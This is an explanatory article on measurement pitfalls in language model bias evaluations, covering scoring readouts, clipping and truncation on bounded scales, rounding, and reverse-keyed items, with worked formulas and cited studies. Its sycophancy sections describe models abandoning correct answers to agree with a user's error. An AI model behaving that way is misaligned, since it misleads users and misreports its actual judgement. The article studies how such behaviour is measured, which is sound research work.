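# How Answer Formats and Rating Scales Create False Biases in Language Model Evaluations

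## What an evaluation of bias records

To evaluate a language model, researchers ask it prepared questions, record its answers and compute a score. Many evaluations measure knowledge or skill. Others look for a bias, a tendency to lean or err in one direction, such as agreeing with users too readily, expressing too much confidence or taking too many gambles. The result is usually stated as a claim about the model itself, such as "model X is sycophantic".

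An evaluation of bias records a model's answers in a response format, the form in which the model has to reply, such as free text, a letter, yes or no, a rating, or a percentage. Evaluators like restricted formats because a program can easily score thousands of replies, but the restriction can also change the answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

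In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues separate four levels in an evaluation: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument and the recorded data. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the idea to the instrument.

### How a model's answer becomes data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

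Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. Greedy decoding can therefore make a slight preference look like a strong one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, sampling at temperature 1 produces "yes" about six times in ten, while greedy decoding produces it every time.

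A readout is the procedure that turns the model's output into a recorded answer. A program may search the text for a letter or number, or a second model may classify it. A third method needs less computation. It compares the probabilities of the permitted labels, such as A to D, as the first token of the reply and records the most probable label, so the model does not have to write out a full reply. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), these probabilities can approximate how often each answer would come up over many identical queries, although not every provider exposes them.

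*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which this readout fails. The model may be about to write "I believe the answer is A", in which case its most probable first token is not a label, and the readout then compares labels the model was unlikely to produce. The model may also be about to write "A possible answer could be C", which the readout records as A.

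Scoring errors can greatly distort measured accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Because replies opened with words like "The" or "Let", measured accuracy fell by 72–88%, and four of the five models scored below the level of guessing. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered about 94% of the loss. Smaller errors have similar effects. In one case in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model answered "Green" and the scorer looked for "green", which is a different token. Such errors create a false bias when they affect some options more than others, as when every reply that opens with the article "A" counts as a vote for option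 A.

### Three biases and their usual scores

Evaluators usually score **sycophancy** as movement of the model's answer towards the user's view. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that the term also covers flattery and validating a user's feelings. The largest group, 44 papers, dealt with models that contradict a correct answer to agree with a user's error. The basic score is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after a user objects or states a view.

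Some answers would change anyway if the evaluator simply asked again. A matched control measures how many: it repeats the same prompt with only the suspected cause removed. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay each conversation with and without the user's line of pushback and subtract:

effect of pushback = flip rate with the line − flip rate without it

On the harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, changed up to 26% of its answers when the line was deleted. An uncorrected flip rate would have counted all of those changes as sycophancy. Even the corrected rate doesn't distinguish a model that notices its own mistake from one that gives in, which is one reason researchers disagree about how to measure sycophancy.

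**Overconfidence** has three meanings in psychology, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, set apart: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against others, and holding beliefs with too much precision. Model evaluations mostly borrow a method in which the respondent answers a question and then gives the probability of being right. Moore and Healy's example is a quiz item on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, with confidence running from 50% to 100%. The score is

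overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

A model that averages 90% confidence and gets 70 of 100 questions right scores +20 points. As Moore and Healy point out, overestimation and excessive precision are the same under this method, so a positive score does not distinguish between them.

An evaluator can take a model's confidence from what it states in words or figures (verbalised confidence) or from its token probabilities, and the two can differ widely. On a hard exam with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that five small models' verbalised confidence was 60–78 points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token-probability confidence. An evaluator using token probabilities can take the raw probability of the chosen label or divide it by the total probability of all permitted labels. For one model on one version of a sentiment test, this choice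 changed the calibration error (the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.891 to 0.066.

**Risk-seeking** shows in choices between a sure amount and a gamble. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the respondent values as highly as the gamble:

- certainty equivalent above expected value: risk-seeking
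- certainty equivalent equal to expected value: risk-neutral
- certainty equivalent below expected value: risk-averse

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount from 5 to 15, repeating each choice 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, meaning it valued the gamble the same as a sure 7.57 tokens, and so counts as risk-averse. The later GPT-5.6 had a certainty equivalent of 9.49, which the paper treats as perfect risk neutrality. The remaining gap of about half a token is most likely due to the sure amounts rising in steps of one, since a model that gambles against a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 is recorded as switching at about 9.5.

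Some evaluations report only the share of gambles a model takes, but that share depends on which gambles it was offered. If every gamble has a higher expected value than its sure alternative, a risk-neutral model will take all of them and appear risk-seeking.

### Random error, directional bias and disposition

A disposition is a tendency of the model that shows up across the settings a claim is about. Two other things can move a score. Random error is variation between repeated answers to the same question that favours no direction. A directional response bias is a lean towards one end of a scale, one label, one position or one word, whatever the question says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put all three into one equation for a single answer *x*:

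*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait, *b* the directional bias and *ε* the random error. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, which is worded so that the same trait produces the opposite answer.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that is neutral on risk (*θ* = 3) but biased one point towards high numbers (*b* = 1) gives a 4 to both "I enjoy taking risks" and "I avoid taking risks", ignoring random error. A questionnaire containing only statements like the first would make this model look risk-seeking. A model that does favour risk (*θ* = 4, *b* = 0) gives the first statement a 4 and the second a 2.

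Repetition averages out random error, provided the ends of the scale do not cut that error off on one side, but it does not reduce *b*. Meyer and colleagues sampled answers at temperature zero, which removes sampling variation but leaves any directional bias in place. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of a disposition, and a better test is whether the pattern recurs with other items, framings and tasks.

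The risk study of Mikaelson and colleagues gives a sense of the sizes involved. Over repeated runs of one prompt, the certainty equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens. Listing the eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time shifted it by up to 1.459 tokens, and no number of extra runs would average that away. (The paper's prose calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four models in this comparison, but the figures are spreads, and they make it the least.)

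### When a bias is a format artefact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2004) describes an experimental artefact as a result that does not show the phenomenon under investigation. Philosopher Carl Craver and anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen add that whether a result is an artefact depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Their example, in WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, is the sparkle that a kidney stone produces on an ultrasound screen. An anatomist would call the sparkles an artefact because the kidney contains none, while a physician would take them as a sign of a stone.

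Whether a measured bias is a format artefact depends on the claim it is used to support. It is an artefact if the claim covers settings where the bias disappears when the same question is asked in a different format. For example, the same data may support the claim that a model picks option A too often in two-option quizzes but not the claim that it is risk-seeking.

Some biases persist when the answer format changes. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* first found its effect using forced choice between two options, with no neutral answer or refusal allowed. The effect also appeared on nine-point rating scales, so the two-option design can't fully explain it.

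When a bias doesn't reappear in a second answer format, the result is harder to interpret, because the second format may be the faulty one. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some bias scores fell when models answered in free text, but the paper acknowledges that overly cautious sorting of those answers into categories may have caused part of the drop. The missing bias is evidence against the original result only if the second format and its scoring could have detected it.

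*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reported a lean towards the word "no" in models' answers about moral dilemmas. A model with this lean says no when a user asks whether it approves of an action, and also when the user asks whether it opposes the same action. The lean is an artefact and is not evidence of the model's moral views. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) traced the largest leans of this kind almost entirely to the answer word and its printed position.

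Suppose, though, that a company uses the model to filter posts and lets it answer only yes or no. The model's lean towards "no" then affects which posts are rejected, and evaluators can correctly say that the filter rejects too many posts when asked "Is this post acceptable?" This doesn't show that the model is cautious, because if the company changed the question to "Does this post break the rules?", the same lean would let bad posts through.

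A model whose answers change with every format is a worse problem. If an evaluator wants to make a general claim about the model, each of its biases is an artefact, and removing them all may leave nothing to measure. Survey researchers have found the same problem in people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, describes respondents who gave essentially random answers to the same question months apart. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, so a better questionnaire would not have uncovered their true view. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether unsuitable questionnaires or a lack of stable dispositions explains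 their results.

Comparing formats that do not share the suspected fault can help show whether a bias comes from the model or the format. Huang had models from three companies rate both courses of action in a set of moral dilemmas on graded scales, and separately state a decision in free text, which another model classified. The ratings and decisions had a median correlation of 0.87, so most models had a stance on those dilemmas even where their yes/no answers obscured it. The format changed answers most where a model rated the two actions about equally, and hardly at all where it clearly favored one. A model can therefore have a disposition on some questions and not others. Where the formats keep disagreeing, an evaluator can report the result from each but has no grounds for calling one the real bias.

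### Inventing, enlarging and hiding a bias

Forced-choice questions can record a preference where a model has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends" alongside the usual two. In questions about stated preferences, the models chose one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced-choice test would have recorded each of those replies as a preference for one side.

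A format can also enlarge a bias that appears in other formats. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. The model was overconfident in all three formats, but an evaluator who asked only for numbers would have reported a much higher rate than one who used either of the other formats.

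Format effects that hide a bias are the easiest to miss, because people rarely recheck a low score. Huang and Zhang found that yes/no and lettered answers reduced the effect of a user's bare challenge more than the effect of an opposing opinion. A benchmark that uses those formats would make some models look harder to sway than they are in free text.

The direction of the error can differ between models in a single study. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation*, Mistral7B was the most biased model tested when answers were closed and the least biased when they were free text. Reordering the options produced a smaller change. Findings in the wider literature also differ on the direction of forced choice's effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' survey answers became more random after correction for option order and labels, another in which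 cultural effects grew stronger when the closed options were removed, and a third that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

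## How limits on the answer turn random error into bias

On a bounded scale, which has a lowest and a highest permitted value, random error does not always average out. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, observed that at the ends of a probability scale "errors have only one way to go". The argument has four steps:

1. A model's answers to the same question vary, and the variation favours neither direction.
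2. The scale has ends.
3. Suppose the true rating, meaning the average the model would give on a scale without ends, is close to one end. A large error towards that end does not fit on the scale, while an equally large error away from it does.
4. The average recorded rating therefore lies further from the end than the true rating, even though no single judgement leaned that way.

Suppose a model's true rating of an essay is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each answer is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Without an upper limit, the answers would be 11 and 7, which average 9. Because the scale stops at 10, the 11 becomes a 10 and the average falls to 8.5. If the errors grow to 3 points, the answers are 10 and 6, and the average falls to 8.

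Now suppose an evaluator adds a distracting paragraph to the prompt, and this only increases the errors from 2 points to 3. The average rating drops by half a point, and the evaluator may conclude that the paragraph lowered the essay's true rating. If the true rating were 1, the paragraph would appear to raise it. If it were 5, errors of either size would stay within the scale in both directions, and the average would remain 5.

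The argument also applies to judgements of probability, which can't go below 0 or above 1. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes biases in people's probability estimates to random errors of memory. If an event never happened, someone trying to recall how often it did can only err by remembering too many occurrences. The paper concludes that researchers who find a systematic bias should rule out random error before they blame faulty reasoning.

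When the true rating is in the middle of the scale, random errors don't bias the average, but they still inflate a score that counts changed answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared survey respondents simulated by a language model with real people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people switched sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. With existing simulation methods, the simulated respondents switched in 14.9–18.1% of cases on one model, although nothing had happened to change their opinions. Tests of sycophancy have the same problem when a model changes its answer without being pressured.

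### How large the shift can be

Real errors come in many sizes. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, and the true rating lies a distance *d* inside the nearest end of the scale. Clipping, which means recording every value beyond the end as the end value, then moves the average inwards by

bias = *s*·φ(*d*/*s*) − *d*·Φ(−*d*/*s*)

Here φ(*d*/*s*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *d*/*s*, and Φ(−*d*/*s*) is the share of answers that would have gone past the end. Clipping removes the overshoot, so the formula gives the average overshoot, counting answers that stay on the scale as zero. It ignores the far end of the scale, which matters only when *s* is large compared with the scale's width.

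| True rating | Answers that would pass the end | Inward shift |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 50% | 0.40*s* |
| One *s* from the end | 16% | 0.08*s* |
| Two *s* from the end | 2% | 0.01*s* |

On a scale from 0 to 10 with *s* = 1.5, the average falls by 0.6 points when the true rating is 10, by about 0.12 when it is 8.5, and by about 0.01 when it is 7.

Human data give a similar figure. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of the error in people's confidence ratings at 0.02, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, which makes *s* about 0.14. Their model predicted a shift of 0.06 at each end, and 0.40*s* gives the same. (The shift contributes to the hard-easy effect, in which people appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.)

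The table also helps check whether clipping is large enough to explain a gap between ratings. As long as the true rating is on the scale, clipping normal error can't move the average by more than 0.40*s*. For errors of any other shape that average zero, the limit is 0.5*s*. With *s* = 1.5, clipping might explain a gap of 0.3 points between two prompts, though that gap may have another cause. Clipping can't fully explain a gap of 2 points.

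An evaluator needs an estimate of *s*, the variation between answers to one question, to use the test. The spread of ratings across different questions won't work as that estimate, because it includes real differences between the questions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) shows one way to estimate such an error, by asking each question in three wordings, computing the variance within each question and averaging those variances.

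Answers near the end of a scale make *s* look too small. When the true rating is exactly at the end, clipping reduces the recorded standard deviation to 0.58*s*, so the limit of 0.40*s* on the bias is 0.68 times the recorded standard deviation. *Under my umbrella* points out that the mean of a set of ratings can equal the top or bottom value only if all the ratings are identical. Ten answers of 10 out of 10 therefore do not show how large the error is. Questions with ratings near the middle give a better estimate of *s*, provided the error is as large there as it is near the ends.

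Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a ceiling could explain a bias they had found. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included an irrelevant earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in this condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell the most, by 0.706 points.

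Many of the original grades were close to 5, the top of the scale, so extra random error could have lowered them. But grades fell almost as much in the 60 combinations of model and text whose original average was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. The average drop was 0.227 points in this group and about 0.25 across all combinations, so the ceiling can't be the main cause.

The distribution of answers can be more informative than the average. GPT-4.1 gave one story an average grade of 5.00 without the earlier score and 4.36 with it, and the probability that the grade began with the digit 5 fell from 0.926 to practically zero. If the earlier score had only added random error around an unchanged true rating of 5, then 5 would still have been the most common answer, so the model's judgement of that story did change.

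### Truncation and rounding

In truncation, impossible values never arise, and their probability is spread over the remaining values. Truncation often describes a language model better than clipping does, because a model asked for a number from 0 to 10 rarely writes 11. Kapetanovic and colleagues had to clip only 18 of 185,271 grades. Some readouts truncate exactly, by taking the probabilities of the permitted labels and rescaling them to add up to one.

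Truncation moves the average further than clipping does. A clipped answer stays at the end of the scale, whereas truncation replaces it with an answer from anywhere on the scale, in proportion to how likely each one was. For normal error the shift is

bias = *s*·φ(*d*/*s*) / Φ(*d*/*s*)

or about 0.80*s* at the end, 0.29*s* at a distance of one *s* and 0.06*s* at two. An evaluator who doesn't know which process is at work should use 0.80*s* as the limit in the size test. Blavatskyy (2007), in *Stochastic expected utility theory*, applies truncated error to the way people value gambles, on the assumption that no error takes a gamble's value above that of its best prize.

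The difference between the two processes matters for interpreting a study of medical ratings. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies score clock drawings from 0 to 5. Such drawings are used to test for cognitive impairment. The test set contained about 100 drawings at each score. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s, and the researchers concluded that the models avoid extreme scores.

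Truncated error would produce this pattern, but clipped error would not. If errors are symmetrical and equally common at every score, clipping leaves at least as many 5s as there should be, because drawings that deserve a 4 but receive a 5 make up for those that deserve a 5 but receive a 4. With truncation, suppose a model is equally likely to give the correct score, one point more or one point less, but chooses only from scores up to 5. It then gives a 5 to half of the drawings that deserve one and to a third of those that deserve a 4. In total it awards 17% too few 5s and 17% too many 4s, even though it has no bias against the top score.

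The pattern persisted when Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored examples to the prompt and when, in a separate test, they removed the medical terms. Both changes left the ends of the scale in place, so neither test can distinguish avoidance of extreme scores from errors that can only go in one direction. A vision model trained on scored drawings closely reproduced the true distribution, which shows that the scale doesn't force the pattern on every rater. But the trained model also made smaller errors, averaging 0.52 points against 0.67 for the best language model.

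Rounding to a few values can distort answers anywhere on a scale, with or without random error. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, at temperature zero. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 answered 95 in 42% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68%.

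Suppose a model rounds its confidence to the nearest multiple of five. If a change to the prompt lowers its confidence from 93 to 92, the recorded answer falls from 95 to 90, five times the real change. If its confidence rises from 93 to 97, the answer stays at 95. Over many questions these errors can cancel out, unless the favoured values are mostly higher or mostly lower than the values they replace. Changing the range doesn't reliably fix this. In Dai and Wang's experiments, the preference for round numbers persisted on irregular scales such as 0 to 73, and answers still clustered near the top when the lowest permitted value was raised to 60.

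### Ceilings and floors

The ends of a scale can also hide real differences. *Distorted correlations among censored data* gives the example of a maths problem so easy for fifth-grade pupils that many earn the highest possible score. This ceiling effect hides the difference between pupils who know only fifth-grade maths and those who also know some of the sixth-grade material. A floor effect occurs when a problem is so hard that many pupils score zero.

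A ceiling on a rating scale can make a model look more sensitive to one influence than to its opposite. If the scale stops at 10, and praise raises the model's true rating from 9 to 11 while criticism lowers it from 9 to 7, the recorded rating rises by one point with praise and falls by two with criticism. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model responds more to criticism.

Ceilings are common when models do the grading. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes developers who wanted to choose between newer and cheaper models for summarising text but found that the grades no longer distinguished them. On three public benchmarks, every average grade for hallucination was at least 9.972 out of 10. Comparing the models on those grades would show no difference even if one existed.

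Models' ratings of their own confidence can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where they varied more. The paper concludes that the ceiling makes confidence ratings less useful, but the correlation across tasks was weak (0.32), and other differences between tasks, such as difficulty, may affect both how much the ratings vary and how well they separate right from wrong answers.

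In a milder form of the problem, a bounded scale can distort the shape of a curve. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses on a scale from −50 to +50, and their ratings changed less with each further increase in the amount. People show the same diminishing sensitivity, but the researchers acknowledge that a bounded scale could have produced it by compressing large values, and that they had not repeated the test on a wider or unbounded scale. They argue that a symmetrical scale would not explain why gains and losses had different curves, but this holds only if both sets of ratings came equally close to their ends of the scale and had errors of similar size. If one set came closer, the scale would compress it more.

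### How well the premises hold

The random error on which the argument depends can remain even at temperature zero, because the output can still differ between runs. *GYROval* cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how the computer grouped requests, and the differences disappeared when the researchers made the calculations independent of that grouping.

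Variation between wordings is a larger obstacle. At temperature zero, a wording may push one question's rating up and another's down, and repeating the same prompts reproduces those errors. Near the end of the scale the errors are still one-sided, so the average over many questions still moves towards the middle. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller that lowering the temperature may only turn variation between repeated answers into variation between questions, which repetition can't reduce. In Miller's true/false calculations, going from temperature 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

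The formulas also assume that errors are as large near the ends of the scale as in the middle, which is doubtful for probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four older models for the probability of various events and repeated each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Smaller errors near the ends would explain this, but so would clipping, which reduces the recorded spread there.

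Token probabilities show the same pattern without clipping. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), differences between runs had a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax function should produce this pattern, because the same change in its inputs moves a probability of 0.5 much further than one of 0.99.

Log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, have no upper or lower limit, and an error of a given size in log-odds changes a probability less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Potash compared models' direct probability estimates with estimates built up from their answers to related questions, and found that rewording moved the gap between the two by 0.16 to 0.64 log-odds, depending on the model. An error of 0.64 in either direction turns 50% into about 65% or 35%, but it turns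 95% into only 97% or 91%, which average 94%, one point too low. If the error had stayed at 15 points, clipping would have produced 100% and 80%, which average 90%, five points too low. A size test that takes *s* from the middle of the scale can therefore overstate the effect of random error near the ends, so a gap with another cause can be mistaken for the result of random error.

Research on people suggests that errors are smaller near the ends of a scale. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, studied why people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The model that best fitted their data assumes that people represent probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1. A model with equal precision everywhere fitted worse, partly because it predicts large distortions at 0 and 1, where people's distortions disappear.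 Evaluators can check a language model for the same pattern, because if random error of constant size causes an inward shift, the shift should be greatest at the ends of the scale.

Answers can also move towards the middle of the scale without any random error when the answer is given. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which a model combines its evidence with a prior expectation. For example, a forecaster might see rain on ten days out of ten, then add one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day. The forecaster would put the chance of rain at 11/12, or 92%, rather than 100%. This answer would be the same every time, so the limits of the scale would not cut off any random variation.

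People may even react to the room left on the scale. *The Geometry of Belief Change*, a master's thesis (Epstein, 2025), analysed three surveys in which 3,427 people answered the same questions twice. In the largest, participants rated political statements from 0 to 100, read a fact for or against each one and rated it again. After reading a supporting fact, people lowered 41% of the ratings that started in the upper half of the scale and 16% of those that started in the lower half. Epstein argues that people tend to move towards the side with more room, and that random error can't account for the whole pattern.

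Part of the evidence for this is weak. Epstein points out that after opposing facts, ratings tended to rise if they had started below about 30 and to fall if they had started above it, so the average change did not reverse direction at the centre of the scale. Random error would produce the same reversal if the facts had lowered people's true ratings to around 30. A separate test found changes that differed from the prediction for random error by an average of 2.8 points, which is small but statistically significant. A language model questioned in a new conversation has no earlier answer to move away from, so it could show a similar tendency only when its first rating is still in the prompt.

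## Leaning towards one end of the scale, one label or one word

Unlike random error, which biases an average only near the ends of a scale, a directional response bias also moves answers in the middle. An evaluator can detect it by also asking the question the other way round.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Questionnaires for people do this with reverse-keyed items. A test of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, may contain the ordinary, or forward-keyed, item "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool".

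In the equation of Meyer and colleagues, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait and *b* the bias. Averaging over many items removes most of the random error and leaves

forward mean = *θ* + *b*

reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The trait has opposite signs in the two lines and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting one line from the other therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

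trait = *m* + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)

bias = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items of an anxiety scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + ½(0.4) = 3.2, just above neutral, and its bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. An evaluator who used only the forward items would score the model 4.2, which looks anxious. An evaluator who used only the reverse items would subtract the answers from 6 and get 2.2, which looks calm.

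If a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score equals the trait plus (1 − 2*p*) times the bias, so the bias cancels completely only when half the items are reversed. With a quarter of them reversed, this model scores 3.7.

When the trait is near the top of the scale, clipping the random error lowers the forward mean and raises the reverse mean by the same amount. This lowers the trait estimate but leaves the bias estimate unchanged. A bias that pushes answers past the end of the scale is harder to remove. With a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1, the forward mean would be 5.5 but can't exceed 5, and the reverse mean is 2.5. The estimates are then 4.25 for the trait and 0.75 for the bias, both too low.

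### A personality test of 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a public questionnaire with 300 statements on five broad personality traits, and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. Ten of the models were proprietary, and the other 46 were open-weight (their developers publish the parameters), with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers presented each statement in a new conversation. For every trait, 40% to 60% of the statements are reverse-keyed.

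The main test correlates the forward and reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

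With enough items to average out random error, the correlation *ρ* also gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = variance of bias / (variance of trait + variance of bias) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2

For neuroticism, the models' correlation of +0.68 gives a bias share of 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Across all five traits, the share was 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

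Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every statement. Without them, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still puts the bias share at 78–87%. The correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse items that contain a negation, so trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either.

Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between absolute bias and log parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was not statistically significant for any of them. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, with clear differences for agreeableness and neuroticism.

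### Whether a large share means a large bias

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because the bias varies a lot or because the trait hardly varies. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points in both models and people, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.1 in models and 0.75 in people. The bias share is then 90% in models and 14% in people, although the two groups are equally biased.

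The absolute figures show that part of the contrast arises this way. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large for openness and extraversion, and was in between for neuroticism. This is a much smaller difference than the shares suggest. The open-weight models were further from the human level.

Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, to remove random error from the human figures. On an index that includes questionnaires and tasks about risk, the average person's bias is 0.09. The proprietary models average 0.23 and the open-weight models 0.48. However, averaging over many people also cancels out the opposite biases of those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree, so 0.09 is too low a standard for judging a single model.

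The study's reliability figures also suggest that the models differed little in the traits. Researchers often check a questionnaire's internal consistency, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. A shared bias produces the same pattern if all the items are forward-keyed. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the models' consistency fell almost in a straight line as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 with few or no reversed items, which most researchers would consider good, but consistency was close to zero when forward and reversed items were balanced.

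In the measurement model, the covariance between two recoded items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they are keyed in the same direction, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they are keyed in opposite directions. A balanced questionnaire has roughly equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so the bias variance mostly cancels and the average covariance is close to the trait variance. Consistency near zero therefore means that the models hardly differed in the trait.

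Models can be alike because they share a strong disposition or because they have none. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models share a pattern of prosocial, self-controlled and stable answers but still differ enough to be told apart. If all models were equally and strongly agreeable, nearly all the remaining variation would be bias, even though each model would have a real disposition. In Meyer and colleagues' data, however, the trait estimates cluster near the midpoint, so a strong shared disposition does not explain why most of these models are alike.

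The data are therefore good evidence that when two models get different scores on such a questionnaire, most of the difference is usually bias. They are weaker evidence that the best models are much more biased than people. They don't show that models lack dispositions, because the questionnaire may not suit models.

Meyer and colleagues argue that the bias is not sycophancy. A general habit of agreeing would push all models the same way, but some leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones. Answers chosen to make a good impression would show up in the trait estimate rather than in the bias estimate, because looking agreeable requires agreeing with the forward items and disagreeing with the reverse ones. The difference in direction rules out a tendency to agree shared by all the models, but a single model with a positive bias could still have one. Even so, the questionnaire contains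 no user opinion for a model to adopt.

The cause of the bias is unknown. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that simulate survey respondents, describes one possible cause. A model that picks a rating such as 4 early on tends to reuse it for similarly worded statements. This can't explain the main result of Meyer and colleagues, because their models saw only one statement per conversation.

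### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Two opposite yes/no questions form a reverse-keyed pair. Huang and Zhang ask models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so they define

yes/no bias = P("yes" to "was it wrong?") + P("yes" to "was it acceptable?") − 1

If a model says "yes" to the first question 60% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, its bias is −0.10, a lean towards "no". A model that always says "no" to both scores −1. This measure is twice Meyer and colleagues' bias estimate, with "yes" coded as 1, "no" as 0 and the midpoint at 0.5.

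People usually lean the other way, towards agreeing with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence and put the effect at around 10%. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation for acquiescence and four other human survey biases. No model matched the human pattern on all five, and typing errors that don't affect people changed the models' answers.

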